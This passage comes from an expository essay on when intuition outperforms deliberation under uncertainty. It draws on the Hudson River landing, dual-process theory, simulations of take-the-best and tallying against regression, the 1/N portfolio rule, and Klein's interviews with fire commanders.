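# When intuition beats deliberation under uncertainty and information overload

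## Intuition, deliberation and what it means for one to beat the other

An intuition is a judgement that comes to mind quickly, without the person being aware of the steps or cues that produced it. Deliberation reaches a judgement through slow, conscious, effortful thinking about options, reasons or calculations. Psychologists have long disagreed about when people should trust each. The disagreement matters most when the future is hard to predict, time is short and there is more information than anyone can weigh, because careful analysis is then difficult and a wrong hunch may go unchecked.

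A well-documented example is US Airways flight 1549. On 15 January 2009 the Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. About three and a half minutes later the captain landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) gives a second-by-second account of the information that reached the two pilots in that time. The air traffic controller offered them several runways at two airports. Warning systems issued 15 alerts in the last minute and a half. The first officer worked through a three-page checklist that Airbus had written for engine failures above 20,000 feet, and spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too damaged to restart. The crew finished about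 a third of the checklist and never reached the instructions for landing on water.

The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra generator, out of order, before anyone had opened the checklist, and the investigators concluded that this improved the outcome. The outcome is hard to credit to intuition alone, though. He told the investigators that he and the first officer had to work almost intuitively, but he also gave reasons for choosing the river, chiefly that a turn back to LaGuardia would have been irrevocable. Some of his impressions were also wrong. He believed he had kept the aircraft safely above its minimum approach speed, but the flight recorder showed it was 15 to 19 knots below that speed for the last 200 feet. The terrain alerts had suppressed the low-speed warning.

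### The terms

A gut feeling is an intuition that its holder experiences as a feeling, such as unease or confidence, and cannot fully justify. Some authors define intuition more narrowly. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in *We Know More Than We Can Tell*, requires that the feeling appear quickly, have an unconscious rationale and rest on long experience. This definition excludes a beginner's snap guess, so it favours intuition over deliberation before anyone has collected any data. The broader definition includes such guesses and leaves open how often intuitions are right.

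Decision theorists distinguish risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, since she knows every possible outcome and its probability. Someone thinking of opening a restaurant faces uncertainty, because he does not know some of the possible outcomes or their probabilities and cannot look them up. The pilots of Flight 1549 also faced uncertainty, because they did not know whether either engine would recover and could not look up the odds.

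A cue, such as the sound of an engine or the smell of smoke, is a piece of information that may help predict what the decision maker cannot yet see. Information overload occurs when cues are too many, or arrive too fast, for a person to weigh in the time available. Time matters as much as the number of cues, so fifteen alerts spread over an hour would not have overloaded anyone.

### Recognition, and the two-system picture

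In the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's influential account of good intuition, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote in 1992. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein endorse this definition of skilled intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Simon and his colleague William Chase had estimated that a chess master remembers 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, learned over about a decade of serious play. A master who glances at a board and thinks of a good move has recognised a pattern, much as anyone can see that a friend looks tired without being able to say how they know.

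Defining intuition as recognition makes it less mysterious and also limits what counts as intuition. If the situation contains no useful cue, or the person has never learned it, there is nothing to recognise, but an answer may still come to mind. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at the most selective American universities get it wrong, as do up to 90% at somewhat less selective ones. The 10-cent answer comes to mind as effortlessly as a chess master's move, but only the chess move fits Simon's definition.

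Psychologists often explain the puzzle by distinguishing two systems of thought. System 1 is automatic, involuntary and almost effortless, and it produces the answer of 10 cents. System 2 is controlled and effortful, and it draws on limited attention. People use it to multiply 17 by 24, fill in a tax form, or check whether 10 cents can be right. Keith Stanovich introduced the labels in 1999, and Kahneman later made them famous. In Kahneman's version and several others, a quick default answer comes first, and effortful thought may or may not correct it.

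In popular use, System 1 makes the mistakes, System 2 fixes them, and the remedy for bad judgement is to slow down. Beucler and De Neys (2026), in *When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)*, call this a simplification that sometimes departs a long way from what the theorists proposed. That is true for at least two of the theorists, Jonathan Evans and Stanovich. Their 2013 paper, *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, lists as fallacies both the idea that intuitive processes are always to blame for bias and reflective ones always responsible for correct answers, and the idea that fast thinking must be intuitive. They define reflective thought as thought that needs working memory (the small mental store in which people hold and manipulate information) and lets a person reason about hypothetical situations. Reflective thought is often slower than intuitive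 thought, but speed is not part of their definition.

There is good evidence for treating speed as separate from intuition. Someone choosing between a holiday she would love and one she would hate will answer at once, whether she uses intuition or deliberation. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) examined two sets of data on such choices. Neither type of choice was systematically faster once they accounted for how strongly people preferred one option. In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Anthony Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) studied people who could help others at a cost to themselves. The very selfish and the very generous decided quickly, while those in between took longer, which the researchers attributed to conflict between the options rather than reflection.

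A slow answer doesn't guarantee useful thought either. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, timed 391 people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions, including the bat-and-ball problem. They found only a weak correlation between time spent and accuracy. People may spend some of that time on something other than looking for the answer. De Neys, in *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning*, lists justifying a response as one of deliberation's four functions.

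That complicates the captain's account of his reasons, which he gave after the event. The cockpit recording helps a little, because in it he asks about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, and rules it out about 35 seconds later. His decision was fast, but it probably involved some deliberation in the air.

Researchers disagree about whether there are two systems at all. Evans and Stanovich now write of Type 1 and Type 2 processes instead, because "System 1" suggests a single system in the brain and they think there are many. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, see little justification for keeping the distinction between intuition and deliberation. De Neys (2021), in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, concludes that no good evidence decides whether the two differ in kind or only in degree. Experimenters do not need to settle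 this dispute to study which does better. They can compare what people answer in three seconds with what they answer after three minutes, however many mechanisms are at work.

### Three contests under one name

"Intuition beats analysis" can describe at least three different contests, and people slide between them all the time.

One comparison is between a person's quick judgement and the same person's slower one. Gigerenzer cites an experiment in which experienced handball players watched a clip of a game. When the clip froze, they immediately said what they would do, and then had more time to study the frozen picture. Their first choice was usually better than their later one.

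Another comparison sets an expert against a statistical formula, an explicit rule that always combines cues into a prediction in the same way. In Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 such studies, most of them of clinical psychologists, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case. But the expert may have thought for an hour before answering, so a win for the formula is a win over human judgement, and not necessarily over intuition.

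The remaining contest is between a heuristic and a complex model. A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores part of the information. For example, take-the-best checks cues in order of validity, or how well they predict, and chooses using the first cue that separates the options. A computer can run both the heuristic and the complex model, in which case the contest doesn't involve intuition.

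An invented example shows that intuition against deliberation, intuition against a formula, and a formula against a simple rule are separate comparisons. A doctor must judge which of 100 patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. Her immediate impression is right for 75 of them, but when she thinks each case over she gets only 70 right. A formula that weighs ten cues gets 80 right, and a rule that uses two cues gets 83. Her intuition therefore beats her deliberation but loses to the formula, which loses to the simple rule. If she had instead got 78 right on reflection, her deliberation would have beaten her intuition, and the other two results would have stayed the same. All eight combinations of wins and losses across the three comparisons are possible.

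Applying the result of one contest to another takes further evidence. Gigerenzer offers some when he argues that people follow simple rules without knowing it, as baseball outfielders do when they run to catch a ball. If intuitions generally work this way, the success of simple rules supports intuition. But a University of Cologne study, *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026), notes that when researchers ask people to choose between options using several imperfect cues, often only a small proportion choose as take-the-best and similar rules predict. The success of take-the-best in computer tests is therefore not evidence for the intuitions of people who choose differently.

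The accident investigators' simulator flights are a good test case for this confusion, because they measured the effect of delay rather than comparing intuition with deliberation. In 15 usable runs, pilots turned for an airport as soon as the engines failed, and in eight of those they reached the runway. In the one run that allowed 35 seconds for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, the pilot did not reach the runway. The investigators had briefed the pilots in advance, so none of them had to make a judgement, whether they turned immediately or after the delay.

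### Better by what standard

Those same runs support opposite rankings of the captain's options, depending on whether the aim is to save the aircraft or the people aboard. An immediate turn back had a fair chance of saving the aircraft, and the river had almost none. But seven of the 15 immediate turns back failed, even with briefed pilots and no time lost, which is a terrible record when lives are at stake, and a direct return to LaGuardia meant crossing Manhattan. The NTSB judged the options by survival and concluded that the river offered the best chance.

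Researchers usually compare intuition and deliberation by accuracy, but an average can hide the errors that matter. Suppose one forecaster misses the night's temperature by two degrees every time, and another is exactly right nine times out of ten and misses by 15 degrees on the tenth. The second has the smaller average error, 1.5 degrees against 2, but a fruit grower who can lose a whole crop to one frost should still hire the first.

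Time and effort matter too. The NTSB cites Swissair flight 111, which caught fire in the air in 1998 and crashed 20 minutes after the crew detected the fire. Their checklist would have taken 20 to 30 minutes. A slightly less accurate method that finishes in time is better in that situation. For some choices, such as a picture for the living room, there may be no right answer, so researchers ask people how satisfied they are. Satisfaction is a reasonable measure, but a satisfied buyer may still have overpaid.

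Three research traditions address these questions, each with its own preferred comparison and standard. Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases programme of Kahneman and Amos Tversky look for systematic errors by comparing intuitive judgements with logic, probability theory or the best available formula. Those in naturalistic decision making, which Klein helped to found, study experienced professionals at work, such as fire commanders who recognise a situation and mentally test a single plan (Klein's recognition-primed decision model). Researchers in the fast-and-frugal heuristics programme, led by Gigerenzer, study which environments allow a simple rule to match or outperform a complex model.

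Gigerenzer complains that fast thinking got its bad reputation largely from experiments on undergraduates doing unfamiliar tasks. This criticism applies to much laboratory work, but not to the study that began the heuristics-and-biases programme in 1969. Its participants were expert methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, and they still made mistakes when they chose sample sizes intuitively.

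The two traditions differ in their standards as well as their subjects. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their record and their reputation among colleagues. Those in Kahneman's prefer to compare experts with a model that makes the best possible use of the same information, which is a much harder test. Kahneman and Klein point out that experienced clinicians can easily outdo novices and still do worse than a simple weighted sum of the cues. The two camps could therefore agree on every clinician's score and still disagree about whether the clinicians are good at their job.

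## Simulations showing why ignoring information can improve a prediction

A simple rule can beat a complex model only if ignoring relevant information sometimes improves a prediction. This can happen because forecasters have to estimate how much weight each cue deserves from past cases, which are often few and partly a matter of luck. If they knew the exact weights, ignoring a cue could not help. Computer simulations can measure how much having to estimate the weights reduces accuracy, because the researcher decides how many past cases each method gets and can repeat the test thousands of times.

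### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians divide the squared error that a method can expect to make into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

In *The bias bias*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) use this equation to explain why simple rules do well. Fitting the same method to many different samples of past cases produces many slightly different predictions. Bias is the gap between the average of those predictions and the truth. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

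Suppose a fertiliser raises the yield of a tomato plant by 0.3 kilograms on average, but yields vary from plant to plant with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. A grower knows the average yield without fertiliser and wants to predict the yield of the next fertilised plant. Whichever method she uses, the variation between plants adds 1 to her expected squared error. If she ignores the fertiliser, her prediction has no variance, but it is 0.3 kilograms too low on average, and this bias adds 0.3², or 0.09. If she instead estimates the effect by averaging the results from n fertilised plants, her prediction has no bias, but its variance adds 1/n. That is 0.2 with five plants, 0.091 with 11 and 0.083 with 12. So with 11 or fewer plants, she predicts better on average by ignoring the fertiliser, even though it works.

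A strong cue is worth using with much less data. If the fertiliser added 0.8 kilograms, ignoring it would raise the squared error by 0.64, and two plants would be enough to make its effect worth estimating.

"More data" can mean more plants, which lower the variance, or more cues, which raise it because each one brings another effect to estimate. Suppose the grower also records nine other features of her plants, none of which affects the yield. She doesn't know that, so she estimates all ten effects. If the errors in her estimates are independent, her variance is now 10/n for a plant that has all ten features, and she needs 112 observations of each effect, instead of 12, to do better than if she had ignored all the features. Someone with information overload is often in this position, with many cues about the current case and few past cases whose outcome they know.

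The same thing happens with real data. Brighton and Gigerenzer took London's daily temperatures for the year 2000, drew 50 days at random, and fitted curves of increasing flexibility to them. The more flexible the curve, the more closely it matched the 50 days. But as flexibility increased, the error on the remaining days first fell and then rose, because the most flexible curves also fitted random variation in the sample, which statisticians call overfitting.

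### Take-the-best and tallying

The two heuristics that researchers have tested most in this way are for judging which of two things has more of something, such as which of two towns has more inhabitants. The table below describes three invented towns. A cue's validity is the proportion of correct answers among the pairs of towns for which it gives an answer. For example, if exactly one town has an airport in 50 past pairs, and that town is the larger in 40 of them, the airport cue has a validity of 80%.

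| Cue | Validity | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-division football team | 90% | yes | yes | no |
| Airport | 80% | yes | no | no |
| University | 75% | no | yes | yes |
| Main-line station | 70% | no | yes | yes |

Someone using take-the-best chooses between two towns by the most valid cue that separates them. Towns A and B both have a football team, so she moves on to the airport. Only A has one, so she answers A without considering the university or the station. Town C has no football team, so she would choose either A or B over C on that cue alone. If no cue separated two towns, she would guess.

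Tallying counts the cues in each town's favour. B has three, while A and C have two each, so tallying puts B ahead of both and leaves the user to guess between A and C. Take-the-best, by contrast, puts A ahead of B. To tally, the user doesn't need to know the validity of each cue, only its direction, for instance that a university suggests a larger town.

Take-the-best and tallying are usually compared with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for combining cues. Regression gives each cue a weight, estimated from past cases, and adds up the results. It also accounts for overlap between cues, which take-the-best and tallying ignore. If nearly every town with a university also has a main-line station, the two cues provide largely the same information, and regression avoids counting it twice.

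### Twenty data sets

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared these methods on 20 real data sets, ten of which came from a regression textbook. The questions included which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate and which of two American cities had more homelessness. They split each of the 20 data sets in half at random, fitted every method to one half and tested it on the other, and repeated this 1,000 times.

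Regression was the best of the three methods at reproducing the half it had been fitted to, but the worst at predicting the other half. It was right on 68% of new cases, compared with 69% for tallying and 71% for take-the-best, where guessing would give 50%. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per question, while the other two used 7.7. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall in *Homo Heuristicus* that they asked audiences to guess the result beforehand. Experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and nobody guessed that it would do better.

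The margins are small, and a gain of three points would not impress anyone who had the data and a computer. But the result undermines the common assumption that a simple rule must give up accuracy to save effort.

One of Brighton and Gigerenzer's comparisons shows that having fewer numbers to estimate can't be the only reason take-the-best wins. They tested a variant that differs only in how it orders the cues. It recalculates each cue's validity using just the pairs that the earlier cues failed to separate, and so takes some account of overlap between cues. The variant has the same form and number of parameters, and it always fits known data at least as well. But when predicting which of two German cities was larger, it was less accurate on new cases. The recalculated validities rest on fewer and fewer pairs, so they depend more on which cities happened to be in the sample.

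Simple rules cannot predict best on every problem, because any two prediction methods are provably equally accurate when averaged over all possible problems. Each method therefore succeeds only where its assumptions roughly fit. Gigerenzer and Brighton report early findings that tallying suits a problem when even the best weighting of the cues explains no more than half of the variation in the outcome, when there are ten or fewer past cases per cue, and when the cues overlap. The number of past cases also matters for take-the-best. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reanalysed the house-price data from the 20 collections. Take-the-best predicted better than regression when both had 20 cases to learn from, but worse when both had 100.

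### Dividing money and spotting lost customers

Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method of dividing money among assets to get the best balance between expected return and risk. To use it, an investor must first estimate each asset's expected return and variability, and how each pair of assets moves together. For 50 funds, that takes 1,325 estimates. An alternative rule, known as 1/N, divides the money equally among the N assets and requires no estimates.

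*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared equal division with 14 optimising models on seven sets of investment data. According to Brighton and Gigerenzer, each model used ten years of past returns to choose a portfolio for the following month, and the ten-year window then moved forward a month at a time until the data ran out. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division. The paper concludes that errors in the estimates more than cancelled the gain from optimising.

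Strategies that are not consistently better than equal division are not necessarily worse, though. Among the 15 strategies, equal division ranked first on certainty-equivalent return (the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the risky one) and second on turnover (how much trading a strategy requires). But it ranked fifth on the Sharpe ratio (the extra return earned per unit of risk).

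Gigerenzer has made a stronger claim, that an investor with 50 funds would need about 500 years of data before Markowitz's method did better than equal division. Collins quotes this in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* and comments that the academic research behind it is messier. Several later teams, including Tu and Zhou in 2011 and Kirby and Ostdiek in 2012, proposed optimising rules that they said did beat equal division. But a new rule may look good only because of the few data sets on which its inventors tried it. To address that problem, Li designed a test that compares 13 such rules with equal division on many data sets and pools the results. More recently, Gelmini and Uberti (2024) replicated the original comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and concluded that equal division is still hard to beat, though some rules may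 do better.

The other contest concerns a problem that every retailer has. Customers seldom announce that they are leaving, so managers must work out who is still active and who has gone for good. Many use a cut-off: a customer who has bought nothing for, say, nine months counts as inactive. Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim (2008) compared such rules with the Pareto/NBD model, a statistical model which assumes that customers buy at random intervals, each at their own rate, until at some unobserved moment they stop. They fitted the model to 40 weeks of transactions and tested both methods on the next 40. Experienced managers supplied the cut-offs. Brighton and Gigerenzer give the proportion of customers that each method classified correctly:

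| Industry | Managers' cut-off | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 83% | 75% |
| Airline | 77% | 74% |
| Music | 77% | 77% |

Brighton and Gigerenzer attribute the result to low variance, since a cut-off rule has only one number to set. This is plausible, but they infer it from the form of the two methods and do not measure the bias or variance of either. The managers' experience may also explain the result. The model had 40 weeks of data, whereas the managers could set the cut-off using what they had learned over years in the business. A model that could draw on their knowledge might have done better. The percentages also count all mistakes equally, although writing off a loyal customer may cost far more than posting a catalogue to someone who has left.

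A competition to predict who would buy insurance provides better evidence that variance matters in business forecasting. Van der Putten and van Someren (2004) measured bias and variance for eight types of model that contestants had entered, and found that variance accounted for nearly all the differences between them. Naive Bayes, which uses every cue but treats the cues as independent, performed best. Many contestants had started with simple models but abandoned them for ones that fitted the known data better.

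### Weak rivals

Critics have asked whether the simple rules won because they were compared with weak methods. In the comparison across 20 data sets, the researchers had converted numerical cues into yes-or-no ones, so that a city's unemployment rate, for example, became high or low. Take-the-best needs little more than that, but regression can use the exact figures. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig report in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* that with the original numbers, the accuracy of regression rose from 68% to 76%. Take-the-best also reached 76%. Even with yes-or-no cues, naive Bayes scored 73%, two points more than take-the-best.

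A draw is still remarkable, because take-the-best nearly always decides on the most valid cue alone, since two cities almost never have the same value when the figures are exact. Katsikopoulos and colleagues admit they cannot fully explain why this works so well.

Defenders of the heuristics also answered the criticism by testing them against stronger methods. Brighton and Gigerenzer used the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, each described by nine yes-or-no cues, and compared take-the-best with logistic regression, decision trees, a simple neural network and two other standard machine-learning methods. Take-the-best was more accurate at almost every sample size. This was only one small data set, however. Nick Chater and colleagues had used the same question in 2003 to compare take-the-best with a different set of methods, including a neural network with an extra layer.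 Take-the-best was at least as accurate as the others when the methods could learn from up to 40% of the cities, but less accurate when they could learn from more.

Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, found a similar pattern with a version of take-the-best that allows for uncertainty about the cue order. It beat logistic regression on three data sets. On the fourth, a much larger one about car mileage, logistic regression was the best method at every sample size except the smallest. Simple rules seem to do best against strong competing methods when there are few past cases to learn from, as the tomato example suggests.

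### The cost of learning the cue order

Take-the-best is easy to use once the cues are in order, but ordering them may take a lot of work. Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson pointed out in 2002 that 83 cities form 3,403 pairs, and that checking nine cues on each pair takes 30,627 comparisons. If the user has to make these comparisons first, the rule saves little work.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues reply that people can learn an order for the cues from others, as a trainee does from a supervisor, and that a rough order is good enough. They gave each method samples of two to ten cases from 19 of the 20 collections. With seven cases, take-the-best using exact figures was right 74% of the time, close to the 76% it reached with half of all the cases. Yet with eight cases or fewer, the three best cues were all out of place more often than not.

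Getting the cues' directions right mattered much more than getting their order right. Two cases were enough to get a cue's direction right about 60% of the time, and ten cases raised this to 80%. Order still made some difference, since take-the-best beat a rule that tried the cues in random order.

This reply shifts the burden onto people's knowledge of directions, which Katsikopoulos and colleagues went on to test. They asked 50 students in Berlin about 51 cues for ten of the questions, such as whether a higher speed limit goes with more accidents or fewer. The students got 67% of the directions right. The researchers then ran take-the-best with the students' beliefs in place of directions and orders learned from data:

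| Source of the cue knowledge | All ten questions | Seven intuitive questions | Three counterintuitive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the cases | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| One student's beliefs (average) | 58% | 65% | 42% |
| The majority's beliefs | 60% | 68% | 42% |

On seven questions, the students' beliefs were nearly as useful as data from half of the cases. On the other three (how long different mammals sleep, how much fuel Americans use, and where accidents happen on a highway), they led to worse results than tossing a coin. The stretches of highway with lower speed limits, for instance, had more accidents, perhaps because the authorities lower the limit where the road is dangerous. The researchers sorted the questions into intuitive and counterintuitive only after seeing the answers, which partly explains the size of the gap. Nobody could have known beforehand which three questions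 the students' beliefs would be wrong about, and people who rely on such beliefs can't tell in advance when they will be wrong either.

### Discounting information instead of discarding it

Parpart and colleagues raise a deeper objection. They accept the results of the contests but dispute the conclusion drawn from them. The tomato grower could halve her estimate instead of trusting it fully or ignoring it. With 11 plants, halving leaves a bias of 0.15, which adds 0.0225 to the expected squared error, and reduces the variance to a quarter of 1/11, which adds 0.0227. The total is about 0.045, half the error of either alternative. Halving is the best of the three options for any number of plants from 4 to 33.

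In Bayesian inference, a forecaster starts with a prior, an assumption about what is likely before seeing the data, and then uses the data to revise it. Halving the estimate amounts to having a moderately strong prior that the effect is small. Trusting the estimate completely amounts to having no prior, and ignoring the cue amounts to having an infinitely strong prior, which no evidence can shift.

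Parpart and colleagues prove that tallying and take-the-best are extremes of the same kind. For tallying they build on ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

(sum of squared errors on the known cases) + θ × (sum of squared weights)

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. Increasing θ pulls all the weights towards zero, which has the same effect as strengthening the prior. If the forecaster already knows each cue's direction, the weights become tiny but equal in the limit. Only the comparison between the two totals matters, so these weights give the same answers as a simple count, which is tallying. A different prior suppresses information about how the cues overlap but leaves the validity of each cue unchanged. At infinite strength, and with a rule to follow the strongest single signal, this prior reproduces take-the-best exactly.

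Parpart and colleagues then tried priors of every strength on the same 20 data sets. An intermediate strength beat the heuristic in all 20, with both kinds of prior. Ordinary regression also beat tallying when both methods started with the correct directions, so some of tallying's earlier success came from regression getting directions wrong in small samples. They conclude that heuristics work because their built-in assumptions roughly match the world, and that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy.

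This is hard to fault as a claim about the best possible method, but it is less decisive for someone choosing a method, because the right amount of discounting depends on facts the forecaster may not know. If the fertiliser did nothing, ignoring it would beat halving its estimated effect, however many plants the grower had. If it added a full kilogram, she would do better to trust her estimate from the fourth plant on. A statistician with a computer and enough cases can look for a good amount of discounting by testing on held-back data, and has little reason not to. Someone without those resources may find that a heuristic is the best method available. Parpart and colleagues acknowledge that the intermediate models may be too demanding for the brain to compute, in which case heuristics would be efficient approximations to them. They leave open which of the two people actually use.

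### Uncertainty about one's own evidence

In *Free Energy Heuristics* (June 2026), Bogdan tries to reconcile the two sides. The paper considers an agent that is uncertain how reliable its own evidence is (its "precision"). Each new cue gives the agent information about the world but also commits it further to a view of its own reliability, which the theory counts as a penalty. Later cues add less and less information, so beyond some point the penalty for another cue exceeds its benefit. Bogdan proves that the best number of cues falls as uncertainty about precision grows. In one numerical check with 30 cues available, it fell from 30 to five. If each cue also outweighs all the later ones combined, the resulting choices are identical to those of take-the-best.

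The proof depends on how Bogdan scores the agent. The agent minimises "expected free energy", a quantity from a theory of the brain called active inference, and the penalty for commitment is part of that quantity. Bogdan acknowledges that the result would not hold if the agent maximised expected utility instead. The theorem therefore does not show that extra cues make predictions less accurate.

Bogdan tested the idea on seven language models, collecting 7,875 responses to 45 questions. The models answered either directly or after instructions to reason at various lengths. Thirty-one of the questions had no determinable answer, and the correct response was to say so. The models did this 77% of the time when they answered directly, but only 62% to 67% of the time when told to reason first. On the 14 control questions, which had definite answers, reasoning made almost no difference. The effect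 was strong in three Qwen models, weaker and inconclusive in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and reversed in one of the smallest models. The effect also fell just short of Bogdan's own threshold in a stricter analysis that let it vary from question to question. None of the seven models was trained specifically to reason at length. The experiment measures how often models say that a question has no determinable answer, which is narrower than good judgement. It did not test people, and Bogdan leaves a comparison with a human panel to future work.

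### Simple rules and gut feelings

People can apply any of these rules without relying on intuition. A manager who uses a nine-month cut-off looks up the date of the last purchase and counts the months, and an investor who follows 1/N divides the money by the number of assets. Both are deliberating, though briefly, and both could follow the rule while feeling certain that it was wrong.

The success of take-the-best in simulations does not show that gut feelings are accurate. The rule was accurate there because researchers chose the cues and a computer learned from recorded outcomes which way each cue pointed. A gut feeling may rest on other cues, or on the right cues read the wrong way round. The evidence that Gigerenzer's baseball outfielder follows a rule without knowing it comes from experiments on players, not from simulations. Once the ball is high in the air, he fixes his gaze on it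 and adjusts his running speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant.

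## Field studies of experienced professionals under pressure

Simulations can measure how accurate a decision rule would be, but they can't show how people actually decide. Researchers in naturalistic decision making study this by watching or questioning experienced professionals who work where goals are vague, conditions keep changing and a mistake can kill. Much of their thinking goes back to a study of fire commanders, the officers who decide where crews and equipment should go at a fire.

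Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco did the study for the US Army in 1985 and first published the findings in 1986. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988) gives the full counts. The researchers tried riding along to fires, but serious ones were too rare to justify keeping observers on call, so they interviewed 26 officers about incidents that had been hard to command. The officers had 23 years of experience on average, and none had less than 12. The 32 incidents comprised 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. Nineteen had happened within the past year.

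Each interview lasted about two hours. The officer first told the whole story, then the interviewers put the events on a timeline and went back through it. At each point where the officer could have acted differently, they asked what he had known, what he was trying to achieve, which other options he had considered and how long he had taken to decide. They counted 156 of these decision points across all the interviews.

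In the standard models of the time, a decision maker listed the options, rated each on every relevant dimension and chose the one with the highest total. The researchers doubted that anyone could do this in a burning building, and expected commanders to compare just two options. They thought this hypothesis was radical, but the commanders usually considered only one option. The table separates a week-long fire at an oil pumping station, which the researchers counted as three incidents, from the other 29 incidents.

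| How the commander decided | 29 incidents | Pumping station | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation and acted on it | 117 | 10 | 127 |
| Compared two or more options | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Devised a new option | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Chose from options that someone else supplied | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All decision points | 134 | 22 | 156 |

Commanders made 122 of the 156 decisions in less than a minute. But speed did not reliably distinguish decisions made by recognition from those made by comparing options. Away from the pumping station, five of the ten decisions in which a commander compared options also took less than a minute.

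In a USDA Forest Service account of the study, one of the researchers recalls that every expert commander claimed never to have made a decision and said he simply followed procedures. But Klein and colleagues found no rule that a complete novice could have followed safely. For example, "Leave if the roof is about to collapse" is useful only to someone who can tell when a roof is about to collapse.

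The proportion of decisions made by recognition, 81%, depends partly on what the researchers counted as a decision. When a commander could think of no alternative to what he had done, they asked what a novice might have tried, and sometimes suggested options themselves. If they had counted only the points at which a commander had more than one option in mind, they would have had 28 decisions. Commanders compared options in 16 of these according to the discussion of the results, but in 18 according to the table, and the researchers do not explain the difference. The main finding is therefore that these commanders seldom thought of a second option, though when they did, they often compared it with the first.

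### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model to describe what they had heard. The commander first recognises the situation as a familiar type, such as a fire in the basement of a house. Recognition gives him a sense of which cues matter, which goals are realistic, what should happen next and what people normally do. If the situation fits the type well, he orders the usual action. If something is unusual, he first imagines carrying out the action at this scene, which psychologists call mental simulation. If the imagined plan runs into trouble, he tries to repair it, and if he can't, he rejects it and considers the next most typical action. He chooses the first action that seems good enough, a strategy Simon called satisficing.

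The procedure always gives the commander an option to act on. If the fire suddenly spreads while he is examining his first option, he can still use it, whereas someone halfway through rating four options on six dimensions has no answer yet.

One of the two rescues shows all the steps. A lieutenant arrived at a highway overpass to find a semi-conscious woman lying face down across the metal bars that held up a road sign. Two of his crew had climbed out and were holding on to her. He recognised that the rescue called for a harness, and first thought of the standard one. But it straps on from the front, and when he imagined turning her over, he saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He judged that attaching it from behind would strain her back, which tests the next day confirmed. He rejected the harness and thought of a second standard device, a strap, which had the same drawback. He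 looked for another way to use the strap, but found none simple enough to explain to his crew. Finally he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It goes on from behind and has a single buckle. He told his crew to use it less than a minute after he arrived.

The belt was a mistake, because it was designed to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat. The woman slipped through it and fell into the arms of firefighters on a ladder that the lieutenant had earlier ordered into place below her. Afterwards he realised that he could have tied a rope to her wrists, but ropes had gone out of use as rescue equipment and he had never thought of one. The model describes his thinking well, but someone who decides this way may not think of the best option.

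Klein's model also includes a good deal of deliberation. The lieutenant thought of the harness through recognition, but he then spent most of a minute consciously working out what would happen if he used it. Imagining hypothetical situations is part of what Evans and Stanovich mean by reflective thought. He did not compare options side by side. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, acknowledge that the model has a deliberative part, but object that Klein treats the intuitive part as the basis of expertise. In the fireground study, most decisions went straight from recognition to action, so that emphasis fits what the commanders reported. But when a commander stopped to run a simulation, we can't credit his success or failure to intuition alone.

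A fire captain led his crew into a house and sprayed water on flames in a back room, with little effect. The room was unusually hot and quiet, and he ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The captain had never suspected a basement fire, and he attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues explain it as a mismatch with his expectations. In the fires he knew, heat, noise and the effect of water went together, and here they did not.

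### Recovering cues that experts cannot name

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for finding the cues behind judgements like the captain's. Researchers who use it assume that experts can't reliably explain their decisions, so they take the expert back through a particular case rather than asking for general explanations. They ask what she saw, when, and what she thought it meant, then infer which cues mattered.

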